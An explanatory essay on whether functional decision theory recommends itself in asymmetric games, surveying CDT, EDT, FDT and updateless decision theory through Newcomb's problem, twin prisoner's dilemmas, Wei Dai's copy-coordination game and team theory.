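# Does functional decision theory recommend itself in asymmetric games?

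## Decision theories, copies and policies

Functional decision theory (FDT) tells an agent to treat her decision as the output of a mathematical function, and to choose the output that gives the best result when it occurs everywhere that function is computed. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) proposed it in *Functional Decision Theory* and held that the correct theory of choice should endorse its own use. A problem arises when somebody copies an agent and gives the two copies different roles in a game. Each copy learns its role and does what FDT recommends for that role, and both can end up worse off than if the original agent had picked some other rule beforehand. *FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, concludes that an agent who foresaw such a game would switch to a rival theory. Whether that is right depends on what the copies suppose when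 they imagine choosing differently.

### What to hold fixed

The theories in this dispute all measure a choice by its expected utility. Take each outcome the act might lead to, multiply its utility (a number for how much the agent wants it) by the probability that it comes about if she does the act, and add up the products:

EU(act) = Σ P(outcome if act) × U(outcome)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* begins with a student who talks himself out of studying for an exam. He reasons that he will either pass or fail, and that studying gains him nothing in either case. His mistake is to hold the result fixed whether or not he studies. If, for illustration, passing is worth 10, the effort of studying subtracts 2, and studying raises his chance of passing from 30% to 80%, then studying is worth 0.8 × 10 − 2 = 6 and not studying is worth 0.3 × 10 = 3.

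Everyone agrees about the student, but not about cases where an act is correlated with a fact it doesn't cause. When a coin of unknown bias lands heads, that is evidence that it will land heads again, even though the first toss doesn't affect the second.

Causal decision theory (CDT) recommends the act with the best expected effects, holding fixed whatever the act does not cause. Evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends the act that would be the best news about how things will turn out. To evaluate an act, the agent supposes she has learned that she did it and lets all her other beliefs shift to match. In functional decision theory (FDT), the agent supposes that her decision function has a different output, changes everything that depends on that output, and holds the rest fixed.

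The standard test case is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or take both. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put the million in the opaque box if she predicted that the agent would take only that box, and left it empty if she predicted that the agent would take both.

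In Newcomb's problem, a CDT agent reasons that her choice cannot affect the past. She therefore assigns the same probability p to the opaque box being full whether she imagines taking one box or both, and for any p, taking both has an expected payoff $1,000 higher. For EDT and FDT, the probability depends on the choice.

| Theory | Chance that the opaque box is full, if she takes one / both | Value of one box | Value of both boxes |
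|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | p / p | p × $1,000,000 | p × $1,000,000 + $1,000 |
| EDT | 99% / 1% | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| FDT | 99% / 1% | $990,000 | $11,000 |

With these payoffs, EDT and FDT recommend taking only one box even if the predictor is much less accurate, as long as she is right more than 50.05% of the time.

EDT and FDT reach the same figures for different reasons, and the smoking lesion problem separates them. In that imaginary world an arterial lesion gives people a love of smoking and also, 99% of the time, lung cancer; smoking itself does no harm. An EDT agent of the standard kind refrains, because smoking would be bad news about her arteries. CDT and FDT agents smoke. A lesion does not model anyone's reasoning, so an FDT agent who imagines deciding otherwise leaves it where it was. (Yudkowsky and Soares think the problem badly confused, since it works only if the agent is ignorant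 of her own desires, and they bring other cases against EDT as well.)

### Two calculators

Yudkowsky and Soares call the link between predictor and agent subjunctive dependence. Two systems are linked in this way when the behaviour of both depends on the same function, even if neither causes the other's behaviour. Their example is a pair of calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both working out 6288 + 1048. Someone who reads 7336 on one can be fairly sure what the other shows, although no signal passes between them. A cosmic ray might upset one of the circuits, so the inference is not certain, but a small chance of error only weakens the link.

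If both calculators are also pink, their matching color is a mere correlation, because the one in Tokyo would still be pink if the buyer in Paris had picked a green one. Ordinary causation, by contrast, is a special case of subjunctive dependence. For example, a scribe who copies down what the Paris calculator displays would have written something else had it displayed something else. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor has an accurate model of the agent's decision function, and that model corresponds to the second calculator.

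If a function returns "one box" on a given input, it does so by logical necessity, just as 6288 + 1048 cannot equal 3159. An FDT agent who imagines a different output is imagining something logically impossible, and Yudkowsky and Soares concede that nobody has a satisfactory account of how to reason about such things. They call this the main drawback of FDT relative to CDT. They also think that discovering from observation which things depend on which function is perhaps the theory's largest open problem. This problem is easy to miss in Newcomb's problem, where the link between the agent's decision function and the prediction is given. Much less is given when two copies have different roles, so readers can disagree about how closely the copies' decisions are linked.

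### Twins who know the same things

In the prisoner's dilemma two players each choose, without communicating, whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The 2017 paper uses a version in which the other player is the agent's perfect psychological twin, and both of them know it. The agent's own payoffs are:

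| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **Agent defects** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The philosopher David Lewis showed in 1979 that the twin prisoner's dilemma is a version of Newcomb's problem. By cooperating, each player in effect puts a million dollars in the other's opaque box. A CDT agent defects, because her choice does not affect her twin's and defecting earns her an extra $1,000 whatever the twin does. Her twin reasons the same way, so each gets $1,000. EDT agents cooperate because cooperating is evidence that the twin cooperates too.

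The rest of the dispute depends on where the following FDT argument fails. The twins share a decision function f, and each knows the same things, x, about her situation. Both do whatever f(x) outputs, and f(x) has only one value. When an FDT agent imagines that f(x) is "defect", she must therefore imagine both twins defecting, which is worth $1,000 to her. When she imagines that it is "cooperate", she must imagine both cooperating, which is worth $1,000,000. She doesn't consider the outcomes in which the twins act differently, so she cooperates purely out of self-interest.

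That argument requires the twins to have the same input as well as the same function. If one twin learns that she is player 1 and the other that she is player 2, the first acts on f(1) and the second on f(2), and it is logically possible for f to return "cooperate" for one and "defect" for the other. Similarly, two calculators of the same make will show different numbers if one is adding 6288 + 1048 and the other 6288 + 1049. Running the same function no longer entails doing the same thing, so the simple argument for cooperating fails.

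Even if the argument for cooperation fails, it doesn't follow that defection is right. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong* imagines twins in a red room and a blue room and proposes a repair. If we swap the colour words in the reasoning that leads the red-room twin to cooperate, the result should be equally good reasoning for the blue-room twin. This looks plausible for a difference like wall colour, which doesn't affect the payoffs, but it is harder to rely on when the difference does affect them. In the LessWrong essay's own game, one copy is a prison guard and the other an inmate, so reasoning that is sound for one might not be sound for the other after the swap.

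### Actions and policies

In this literature, an observation is whatever the agent has learned by the time she chooses, including which role she holds. A policy assigns an action to every observation she might make. In action-level choice, the agent chooses an action for the observation she has actually made, holding fixed the actions for other observations. In policy-level choice, she chooses the whole policy at once and then takes the action it assigns to her observation.

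A dropped telephone call shows the difference between choosing an action and choosing a policy. One person placed the call and the other received it, and they reconnect only if one redials while the other waits. If the person who placed the call chooses at the action level, she takes the other's habit as given. She should wait if she expects people who receive calls to redial, and redial if she expects them to wait. If she chooses at the policy level, she compares complete rules, such as "redial if you placed the call, wait if you received it", and sees that this one reconnects the call. The reverse rule also works, so two people who agree on one of these rules in advance won't have to guess what the other will do.

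For a lone agent whose choices for different observations do not interact, the two levels are equivalent. They can differ for copies, because one copy may be acting on the part of the rule that the other holds fixed. Under updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai developed on LessWrong, an agent acts on the plan that looked best before its observations and does not revise that judgement afterwards. *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011) describes the procedure for a version called UDT1.1. Before receiving any input, the algorithm calculates the expected utility of every possible mapping from inputs to outputs and keeps the best one, f*. When it receives an input X, it returns f*(X) without further calculation.

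Dai's first version did not work this way. He had assumed that choosing each local action well would produce a good overall strategy, until he found an apparent counterexample. *UDT1.01*, a later series of forum posts, quotes his explanation. The FDT of the 2017 paper has a similar ambiguity. Its formula compares individual actions given the observation the agent has actually made, but Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that they prefer a version that ranges over policies. They add that the choice matters in certain dilemmas with several agents, though in none that their paper discusses.

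### Before and after the role is known

Anyone comparing policies still has to choose whether to evaluate them before or after the agent learns her role. The first method averages expected utility over every role she might have been given, while the second counts only her actual role.

Suppose two housemates toss a coin each evening for a shared car, and the winner can drop the loser off on the way. The detour costs the winner 10 minutes and saves the loser 30. Before the toss, a rule that the winner gives the lift is worth ½ × (−10) + ½ × 30 = 10 minutes to each of them, so both should want it. After the toss, a winner who counts only her own evening sees the lift as a loss of 10 minutes. This would be true even if she were choosing a whole policy for both of them, so choosing between policies does not by itself commit anyone to judging them as they would have before the toss.

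An agent's observations, like her role, can make the two evaluations disagree. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a Newcomb problem in which both boxes are transparent, and the predictor puts $1,000,000 in the second box only if she predicts that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. If the agent sees the million, taking both boxes is worth $1,001,000 in that situation and taking only the second is worth $1,000,000. Averaged over what the predictor might have done, however, a policy of leaving the $1,000 when both boxes are full is worth $990,010 and a policy of taking it is worth $11,000, assuming that under either policy the agent takes the $1,000 if the second box is empty. CDT and EDT agents who see both boxes full take both, while an FDT agent leaves the $1,000.

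Schwarz, a critic of functional decision theory, says the intuition behind this verdict is that whether a pattern of behaviour is rational depends on how good it is for the agent. A causal decision theorist can accept much of that and still reject the verdict. According to a reply in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it may be rational in the ordinary Newcomb problem to cultivate a disposition to take one box, but irrational to act on it when the time comes.

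### Asymmetric games

A game is asymmetric when its players hold different roles, with different information or different payoffs. Textbooks usually mean different payoffs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* explains that in the symmetric version of that game, both players have the same four payoffs: T for defecting alone, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and S for cooperating alone, with T > R > P > S. In the asymmetric version, each player can have her own four payoffs. If each player's payoffs keep that order, both still have reason to defect and both still prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, so the dilemma doesn't depend on comparing one player's utilities with the other's.

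Under FDT, twins with different payoffs still cooperate if they have the same information. Suppose the organiser of the twin dilemma doubles every payoff for one twin and tells both that she has done so, but not which twin it is. The payoffs are now asymmetric, but the twins know the same things, so they still compute the same f(x) and FDT still has them cooperate. Suppose the organiser then tells each twin whether her own payoffs are doubled. The payoffs stay the same, but one twin now acts on f(doubled) and the other on f(ordinary), so an FDT agent who chooses one action at a time can no longer assume that her twin's choice will follow her own.

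## Why a decision theory was expected to recommend itself

An FDT agent switching to a rival theory is a problem for FDT only if a good theory should recommend itself. Philosophers disagreed about this long before FDT existed, first about character traits and later about decision procedures.

### Dispositions

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagined a robber who breaks into a man's house and threatens to shoot his children one by one unless he opens the safe. The man has a drug that would briefly make him wildly irrational. Once he takes it, threats no longer move him, so the robber gains nothing by making them. Taking the drug is therefore rational, although it makes the man act irrationally. Parfit thought that, under a single theory, it could be rational to acquire a disposition and irrational to act on it, without the theory being contradictory or false.

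David Gauthier drew the opposite conclusion in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He compared people who break an agreement whenever it pays with people who keep agreements as long as they expect the other side to do so. If others can usually tell the two apart, the second kind of person receives offers of cooperation that the first never gets, so it is rational to become that kind of person. Gauthier then argued that if a disposition is rational to have, the acts that express it are rational too, even an act that leaves the agent worse off on that occasion. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) cites a 1994 work of his as a forerunner of theories that choose whole policies.

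In Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, a billionaire will pay $1,000,000 to anyone who at midnight intends to drink a toxin the next day that causes a day's illness. The money arrives before it is time to drink. According to *Newcomb's problem and its conditional evidence*, both this puzzle and Newcomb's problem show that a person can have a reason to intend an act without having a reason to do it. That fits Parfit's view better than Gauthier's.

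### Paying to be bound

In Newcomb's problem, the disagreement can be measured in dollars. Suppose a CDT agent hears about the game a day before the predictor examines her, and someone offers to sell her a device that will force her to take only the opaque box. If she installs it, her expected payoff is $990,000. If she doesn't, she foresees that she will take both boxes, and her expected payoff is $11,000. Because installing the device affects what the predictor will find, CDT recommends buying it at any price below the difference, $979,000.

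Once the predictor has filled the boxes, the same theory recommends taking both for the extra $1,000, so an agent who installed the device would now pay up to that amount to have it removed. Her preferences about money have not changed. Her choice on the first day could affect the prediction, which she now treats as fixed.

Two-boxers can accept the first half of this. Schwarz calls it uncontroversial that an agent who can commit herself to one box before the prediction should do so. Soares and Fallenstein credit Burgess (2004) with explaining that CDT recommends paying for the chance to precommit (to settle a later choice in advance). Burgess divides Newcomb's problem into two stages, before and after the predictor has her information. In the first stage the agent should commit herself to one box, and in the second the evidence favours taking both.

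A firm intention may not be enough to precommit. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, distinguishes two senses in which an agent might be able to bind herself. She might have extra acts available, each of which leads straight to the outcome of some plan, as the device does. Or she might have unusual willpower and always carry out her plans. Willpower doesn't help an agent who keeps following CDT, because the theory recommends taking both boxes when she reaches them, and if she takes one she is no longer following it. To get the $990,000, she needs an act that removes the later choice or changes how she will make it.

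CDT can also favour one plan and then recommend different acts when the prediction has already been made. In Newcomb Insurance, a puzzle from Arif Ahmed's book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, the transparent box is empty, and the opaque box holds $100 if the predictor expected the agent to take one box. After choosing, but before seeing what is inside, the agent must bet on whether the predictor was right about her. Betting "right" wins $25 or loses $75, and betting "wrong" wins $75 or loses $25.

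| Plan | Payoff if the predictor expected one box | Payoff if she expected both |
|---|---|---|
| One box, then bet "right" | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, then bet "wrong" | $75 | $75 |
| Both boxes, then bet "right" | $25 | $25 |
| Both boxes, then bet "wrong" | $175 | −$25 |

A CDT agent who compares whole plans holds the prediction fixed. Whatever the predictor expected, taking one box and betting "right" then earns $50 less than taking both boxes and betting "wrong", and taking both boxes and betting "right" earns $50 less than taking one box and betting "wrong". She should therefore reject every plan that ends with betting "right". But when she comes to bet, she trusts the predictor. If she thinks the predictor is 99% accurate, betting "right" is worth $24 in expectation and betting "wrong" is worth −$24, so she bets "right".

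*Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, a defence of CDT, accepts this mismatch. It argues that an agent controls only her present choice and should treat her later choices like another person's. Two strangers who both defect in a prisoner's dilemma would have done better if both had cooperated, but neither could have brought that about alone. On this view, the plans being ranked are not things the agent can choose.

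### Foreseeable regret

In *No Regrets*, Arntzenius (2007) proposed a different test, that a rational person should not be able to foresee that she will regret her decision. He named this Piaf's maxim, after Édith Piaf, who sang "Non, je ne regrette rien".

He argued that EDT fails the test in a small version of Newcomb's problem. Box B holds $1, and box A holds $10 if the predictor, who is 90% reliable, expected Mary to take only A. EDT values taking A at $9 and taking both at 0.9 × $1 + 0.1 × $11 = $2, so Mary, who follows EDT, types "A" into a computer. Before anyone acts on her instruction, she sees what the boxes contain. Arntzenius supposes that by then she is slightly unsure what she typed, so that both acts still have a value for her. If A is empty, EDT now values taking it at $0 and taking both at $1. If A holds $10, the values are $10 and $11. In either case she will wish she had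 typed "both", and she knows this when she types "A". A CDT agent avoids this regret because she types "both" from the start.

CDT also fails in a case where Johnny can press a button that kills all psychopaths. Pressing it is worth 10 to him if he is not a psychopath and −100 if he is, and not pressing is worth 0. He thinks there is a 1% chance that he is a psychopath, so under CDT the expected value of pressing is 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 100 = 8.9. But he also thinks that only a psychopath would be likely to press. Once he is sure that he will press, the chance that he is a psychopath rises to 90%, and the expected value of pressing falls to 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 100 = −89. (The paper prints −80.) To fix this, Arntzenius proposes that Johnny adjust his confidence that he will press until he has no reason to adjust it further, which happens at about 10%.

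A decision theory can pass Arntzenius's test for regret and still fail to recommend itself. In Newcomb's problem, a CDT agent passes the test, yet the day before the prediction she would have paid almost $979,000 for a device to stop herself from following CDT. The test measures whether the value of an act changes when the agent learns more about boxes that are already full or empty, whereas the amount she would pay for the device depends on what she can do before the boxes are filled.

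Arntzenius also did not think it counted against CDT that its followers end up poorer. In a small version of the Newcomb problem with transparent boxes, CDT and EDT agents find box A empty, while people who would leave the $1 behind get $10. He called those people insane and concluded that a reward for insanity is not an argument for it. But FDT recommends leaving the dollar, so anyone who uses wealth as evidence for FDT must explain why this wealth is not merely a reward for irrationality.

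EDT agents would also pay to change their own decision procedure. Soares and Fallenstein describe an investor who sees a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher who knows whether there is a scandal and can predict the investor perfectly sends it a message asking for $100 million in just two cases: there is no scandal and the investor would pay, or there is a scandal and the investor would refuse. The message explains all this. An EDT agent that receives it pays, because paying would be evidence that there is no scandal.

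Before any message arrives, an investor who would pay has a 99.6% chance of losing $100 million and a 0.4% chance of losing $150 million, an average loss of $100.2 million. An investor who would refuse loses money only if there is a scandal, an average loss of $0.6 million. At that point, EDT itself ranks the procedure that refuses higher, because choosing it gives no evidence about the scandal.

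### The successor a CDT agent would build

Soares and Fallenstein asked what an artificial agent that follows CDT would turn into if it could rewrite its own code. If such an agent would repair its own decision theory, its programmers might not need to find the right one first. Soares and Fallenstein borrowed the philosopher Brian Skyrms's 1982 idea that choosing a decision procedure is itself a decision problem.

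Their example is a prisoner's dilemma against a copy. Mutual cooperation gives each player 2, and mutual defection gives each 1. If only one player defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. A CDT agent learns that an experimenter will soon copy it and have the two play each other. If the agent does nothing, both will defect and it will get 1. If it rewrites itself to cooperate before it is copied, the copy will inherit the change, both will cooperate, and the agent will get 2, so CDT recommends the rewrite.

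Now suppose that the agent missed this opportunity and gets another after being copied. Let p be the chance that the other copy ends up cooperating. Rewriting itself to cooperate is worth 2p, and staying as it is and defecting is worth 3p + (1 − p) = 2p + 1. The agent holds p fixed because neither copy affects the other, so CDT now recommends that the agent stay as it is. Both copies reason this way, so each gets 1.

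In general, a CDT agent who can rewrite herself at time t will build a successor that keeps judging acts by their effects as seen from time t. In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, Oesterheld describes the rule as doing what the agent at time t would have precommitted to do in the present situation. In Newcomb's problem, the successor takes one box only if the prediction is based on the agent as she was after the rewrite. If she rewrites herself on Monday and the predictor examines her on Tuesday, the successor takes one box, because the rewrite affected what the predictor saw. If the predictor examined her on Sunday, the successor takes both boxes, even if nobody fills them until Wednesday.

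Other people can exploit this limit. In Soares and Fallenstein's Retro Blackmail problem, a researcher has obtained an agent's original source code. He can release a virus that will cost both of them $150 million unless the agent pays him $100 million, and he will release it only if he is confident that the agent will pay. Before he decides, the agent can install a patch that makes it refuse. He knows this and works out from the original code whether the agent will install the patch.

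A CDT agent, or any successor it would have built, reasons that the patch cannot affect a prediction based on its old code. It therefore treats the probability q that the researcher releases the virus as fixed. If he releases it, the agent loses $150 million with the patch and $100 million without it, so the patch has an expected cost of q × $50 million. The agent doesn't install the patch, the researcher foresees this and releases the virus, and the agent pays. According to Soares and Fallenstein, an agent certain that the blackmail was coming might even pay $49 million to avoid the patch.

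If the agent had treated its decision and the researcher's prediction as outputs of the same function, it would have supposed that if it installs the patch, the researcher predicted that it would, and so there is no virus. CDT never leads an agent to reason this way about past predictions, so the choice of starting theory still matters even if the agent can improve itself.

### A definition, and what it leaves open

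An agent running theory T chooses which procedure will make her later choices. Let V_T(R) be the value that T assigns to having procedure R make them, worked out as T would work out the value of any other act. T endorses itself if no available procedure scores higher by T's own evaluation:

V_T(T) ≥ V_T(R) for every available procedure R

By CDT's own calculation, the day before the Newcomb prediction, following CDT is worth $11,000 and taking one box is worth $990,000, so CDT does not recommend itself in that case. In *On choosing how to choose*, Pettigrew (2023) describes the test of whether a theory recommends itself as a "meta decision problem", in which the agent chooses between decision theories without knowing which problem they will face. He argues that a theory that fails this test cannot be correct, but defenders of CDT need not accept that claim.

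The definition leaves six things open, and each can change the verdict.

Whether CDT recommends itself depends on which problems the agent expects to face, and how often. A CDT agent who expects only exams, with no predictors or copies, has no reason to give up CDT. Suppose instead there is a 1% chance of the Newcomb problem and a 99% chance of meeting a donor who gives $20,000 to anyone she predicts would take both boxes in it. On average, becoming a one-boxer gains 0.01 × $979,000 = $9,790 from the Newcomb problem and loses 0.99 × $20,000 = $19,800 from the donor, so CDT still recommends itself. Pettigrew makes a similar point against arguments based on a theory doing badly in one chosen situation, since a tool that fails there may make up for it elsewhere. The 2017 claim that FDT is stable covers only fair problems, which excludes a donor who pays people for running some other theory.

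Whether a decision theory recommends itself depends partly on which alternatives are available. If the only alternative to CDT is a rule of leaving both boxes behind, CDT endorses itself even before the Newcomb prediction. With a longer list, every procedure can have a better rival. In a case that Meacham discusses, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, worth ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on to Eve, and offers them to her one at a time. If she accepts infinitely many, she loses 10. Each piece is worth taking whatever she does about the others, so she takes them all and ends with 1 − 10 = −9. If she can bind herself to stop after ten pieces, she gets about 0.999, but stopping after eleven is slightly better, and so on for every stopping rule.

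Whether a decision theory recommends itself can depend on when the agent evaluates it and what the agent knows by then. In counterfactual mugging, a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails, she asks the agent for $100. On heads, she pays the agent $10,000 if she predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. Oesterheld calculates that, before the toss, a commitment to pay has an expected value of ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950. After the coin has landed tails, an agent who counts only what can still happen sees paying as a loss of $100. A theory that recommends refusing at that point can fail to endorse itself before the toss but endorse itself afterward.

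**The same acts or the same procedure.** Suppose someone offers a CDT agent $1 to replace her reasoning with a table that lists the act CDT would have recommended in every problem she might meet. She should accept if nobody she deals with cares how she reaches her decisions. CDT then fails the definition as it stands because she gets $1 more with the table, even though she will still make exactly the choices CDT recommends. CDT would pass a test that checked only whether a CDT agent approves of the choices it recommends.

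Without the $1, the table and CDT score the same. The definition above counts a tie as endorsement, and so does Pettigrew's, which requires only that a theory permit choosing itself. If a theory had to beat every rival outright, it would fail because a table of its own answers would tie with it. But counting ties makes the test easy to pass. Pettigrew points out that a theory that permits every option recommends itself, and nobody thinks such a theory is correct.

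Oesterheld describes a 20-player game in which CDT recommends that an agent change herself only if the change also binds her copies. Cooperating gives each of the other players $2,000, and defecting gives the player herself $5,000. A CDT agent learns that tonight a superhuman being will make 19 copies of her to be the other players. If she hypnotises herself into cooperating this evening, the copies inherit the change and she expects 19 × $2,000 = $38,000 instead of $5,000, so CDT recommends the hypnosis. If she waits until morning, the hypnosis binds only her. She then gives up $5,000 without changing anyone else's choice, so CDT recommends against it. An FDT agent who wakes among her copies, knowing only what they know, cooperates without the hypnosis.

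## The 2010 problem with choosing one action at a time

In 2010 Wei Dai found a game that his own updateless decision theory could not solve, even though the two copies playing it want exactly the same outcome. His first version of the theory, now called UDT1, already judged acts as they looked before the agent's observations, but it chose only one act at a time. McAllister writes the rule as a formula. When the algorithm receives an input X, it gives each possible output Y the value

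EU_X(Y) = Σ_E M(X, Y, E) × U(E)

and returns the output with the highest value. Here E is a complete history of everything the agent cares about, U(E) is the utility of that history, and M(X, Y, E) is the probability that it would come about if the algorithm returned Y on receiving X. Dai called M a "mathematical intuition". Among other things, M has to settle what the agent's copies would do if she returned Y, and Dai did not explain how it does so.

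### Two copies who must differ

In Dai's game, a reliable predictor tells the agent that she has just been copied and that the copies are numbered 1 and 2. Each copy knows its own number and picks A or B without talking to the other. Each gets $10 if their picks differ and nothing if they match.

Copy 1 acts on f(1) and copy 2 on f(2). To find the value of A, copy 1 needs to know what f(2) would be if f(1) were A.

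Suppose that f(1) = A implies f(2) = A. Nothing in the game favours either letter, so f(1) = B should imply f(2) = B. Both copies then expect $0 from either option, so neither can find a way to win the $10.

Suppose instead that f(1) = A implies f(2) = B. By the same symmetry, f(1) = B implies f(2) = A. Copy 1 now expects $10 from either option, so it might as well pick A. But copy 2 reasons the same way and also picks A. Each gets $0, and the assumption that their picks would differ was false.

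Treating the other copy's pick as independent doesn't help. If copy 1 thinks copy 2 will pick A with probability q, then A is worth $10 × (1 − q) to copy 1 and B is worth $10 × q. At q = ½ the two options tie. At any other value, two copies with the same estimate of each other pick the same letter and earn nothing. If they tossed coins instead, each would earn $5 on average.

Some readers on LessWrong replied that the puzzle was easy, and Dai agreed, saying he had only meant to ask whether an agent could solve it by considering logical correlations alone. One commenter pointed out that some UDT1 agents do solve it. For example, M could make copy 1 certain that copy 2 will pick B whatever happens, and make copy 2 certain that copy 1 will pick A. Copy 1 then values A at $10 and B at $0, copy 2 has the opposite values, and both get paid. Another commenter called this cheating, because whoever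 wrote M had already chosen the strategies. So UDT1's formula is compatible with the right answer but doesn't help an agent find it.

Breaking the tie doesn't fully solve the problem either. Suppose that each copy gets $12 if copy 1 picks A and copy 2 picks B, and $10 if they do the reverse. If both assume that their picks will differ, copy 1 picks A and copy 2 picks B, which makes the assumption correct. If both assume that their picks will match, each option is worth $0, so both copies may pick A, which makes that assumption correct too. The payoffs don't determine which assumption M should make.

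### Choosing the whole policy first

Dai's repair, UDT1.1, evaluates complete policies and follows the best one. McAllister's formula for the value of a policy is

EU(f) = Σ_E M(f, E) × U(E)

where M(f, E) is the probability of history E if the algorithm carried out the whole policy f. The algorithm no longer has to guess what f(2) would be if f(1) were A, because each policy on the list specifies both. Dai's game has four:

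| Policy | Copy 1 picks | Copy 2 picks | Each copy gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| A for either number | A | A | $0 |
| B for either number | B | B | $0 |
| A for 1, B for 2 | A | B | $10 |
| B for 1, A for 2 | B | A | $10 |

The last two policies tie. If the algorithm breaks ties by taking the policy listed first, it chooses "A for 1, B for 2". Neither copy has used its number yet, so both do the same calculation and choose the same policy. Each then looks up its own number, and copy 1 picks A while copy 2 picks B.

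UDT1's copies also faced a tie, but it was between actions, so using the same tie-break led them to the same action. When the tie is between policies, the same tie-break leads them to the same policy, which is what they need. If each copy tossed a private coin to choose between the two good policies, half the time they would choose different policies and therefore pick the same letter.

Unlike the two people on the dropped telephone call, Dai's copies don't have to agree on a rule in advance, because they run the same code. Dai called the repair straightforward only when all the agents have the same source code and preferences, and he suspected that no such method might exist for agents with different preferences.

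### Stable policies that are not the best

An agent who chooses one action at a time can also get stuck on a bad policy. Suppose each copy picks S or T. If both pick S, each gets 10. If both pick T, each gets 1, and if they pick differently, each gets 0.

The policy "T for either number" is worth 1. If only one copy switches to S, the payoff falls to 0, but if both switch, it rises to 10. An agent who thinks the other copy will pick S with probability q values S at 10q and T at 1 − q, so she picks T whenever q is below 1/11. If both copies expect T, both pick T and their expectations are correct, so neither has a reason to switch.

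An agent who assumes that the copies always make the same choice would choose S and get 10. In Dai's game, the same assumption makes the $10 seem impossible to get. So UDT1 needs a different assumption in each game about how the copies' choices are linked, whereas UDT1.1 finds the best policy in both games by comparing the four payoffs.

Economists had studied this difference decades earlier. Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner developed a theory of teams, in which the members share one objective but act on different information. Varaiya (1972), in *Trends in the Theory of Decision-Making in Large Systems*, gives a formal version. A state of the world s occurs with probability p(s). Member i observes ηᵢ(s), and her rule δᵢ assigns a decision to each thing she might observe. The team's expected utility is

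Ω(δ) = Σ_s p(s) × u(s, δ₁(η₁(s)), …, δ_N(η_N(s)))

A set of rules is optimal if it makes Ω as large as possible. Varaiya calls a set δ* "person-by-person satisfactory" if no member can raise Ω by changing her own rule while the others keep theirs:

Ω(δ*₁, …, δ*ᵢ, …, δ*_N) ≥ Ω(δ*₁, …, δᵢ, …, δ*_N) for every member i and every alternative δᵢ

If the members are copies 1 and 2, "T for either number" fails the first test but passes the second, since 1 is more than 0.

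In some teams the two tests coincide. *On the Existence of Optimal Policies* (2014) recounts that Radner proved in 1962 that if a team's costs are smooth and strictly convex, the only set of rules that is optimal person by person is also the best overall. Krainak, Speyer and Marcus later relaxed his conditions, according to *A Theory of Information Architecture for Networked Decisions* (2026). Under Radner's conditions the payoff is like a single rounded hill, so a walker who can't get higher by going north, south, east or west is at the top. The game with S and T has two peaks, even if the copies randomise. If they pick S with probabilities p and q, the payoff is 10pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), and neither copy can raise it alone from p = q = 0.

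By contrast, no member can improve on the best policy by changing only their own strategy, because the result would be a better policy than the best. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022), in *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*, credit Marschak and Radner with this "obvious point". In game theory terms, the best policy for a team is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by departing alone. The forum post *Buridan's ass in coordination games* describes a similar result for a single player without memory. Under certain assumptions, CDT permits every action she might take under the best overall policy.

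Emmons and colleagues also give an example close to Dai's, in which two self-driving taxis choose between two groups of passengers, one going home and one going to work. The payoff is 2 if the taxis serve different groups and 1 if they serve the same group. If the taxis must follow the same instruction and nothing distinguishes them, the best instruction is to toss a fair coin, which earns 1.5 on average. This is a Nash equilibrium, since once one taxi tosses a coin, the other's choice doesn't affect the average payoff. But if the taxis are numbered, the single instruction "home if you are 1, work if you are 2" earns 2. When copies observe different things, the argument that they must act alike fails, and one shared policy can give them different jobs.

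### One agent or several

Dai thought that timeless decision theory, which Yudkowsky developed before FDT, probably had the same fault as UDT1, but said he didn't understand it well enough to be sure. The formula in the 2017 FDT paper also compares single actions. One commenter called it a downgrade from UDT for this reason, though FDT can be repaired in the same way.

The commenter also disputed the footnote that limits the difference to dilemmas with several agents. In the commenter's counterexample, a lone agent will learn whether some mathematical quantity is 0 or 1, which she considers equally likely, and will then take action 0 or action 1. A predictor knows her source code but not the quantity. The predictor estimates p₀, the probability that she takes action 1 if the quantity is 0, and p₁, the probability that she takes it if the quantity is 1. Her utility depends only on these estimates:

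U = p₀ − 100 × (p₀ − p₁)²

If she never takes action 1, her utility is 0. If she always takes it, her utility is 1. Taking it only when the quantity is 0 gives her 1 − 100 = −99, and taking it only when the quantity is 1 gives her −100. So an agent who expects to take action 0 in the other case will take action 0 in this one too, even though always taking action 1 is better.

An agent gets stuck in this trap only if she must choose a definite action. If she can randomise, raising p₀ from 0 to 0.005 gains her 0.005 − 0.0025 = 0.0025, and she can then gain again by raising p₁ to match. The only policy she can't improve by adjusting one probability at a time is p₀ = p₁ = 1.

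Soares conceded that the footnote was wrong and defended a weaker claim, that choosing policies matters only in problems equivalent to ones where several instances of the agent must coordinate before they observe anything. He also thought that he and others had credited policy-level choice with results that really come from not updating on observations. In their 2014 paper, Soares and Fallenstein had illustrated policy selection with a simpler form of their virus blackmail, in which the agent has no patch to install. CDT recommends paying once the virus is out. An agent who judges from before the release loses nothing by refusing, because the blackmailer foresees the refusal and never releases the virus. The agent needs to settle her response to only one observation, so UDT1 refuses as well. The same is true of the Newcomb problem with transparent boxes.

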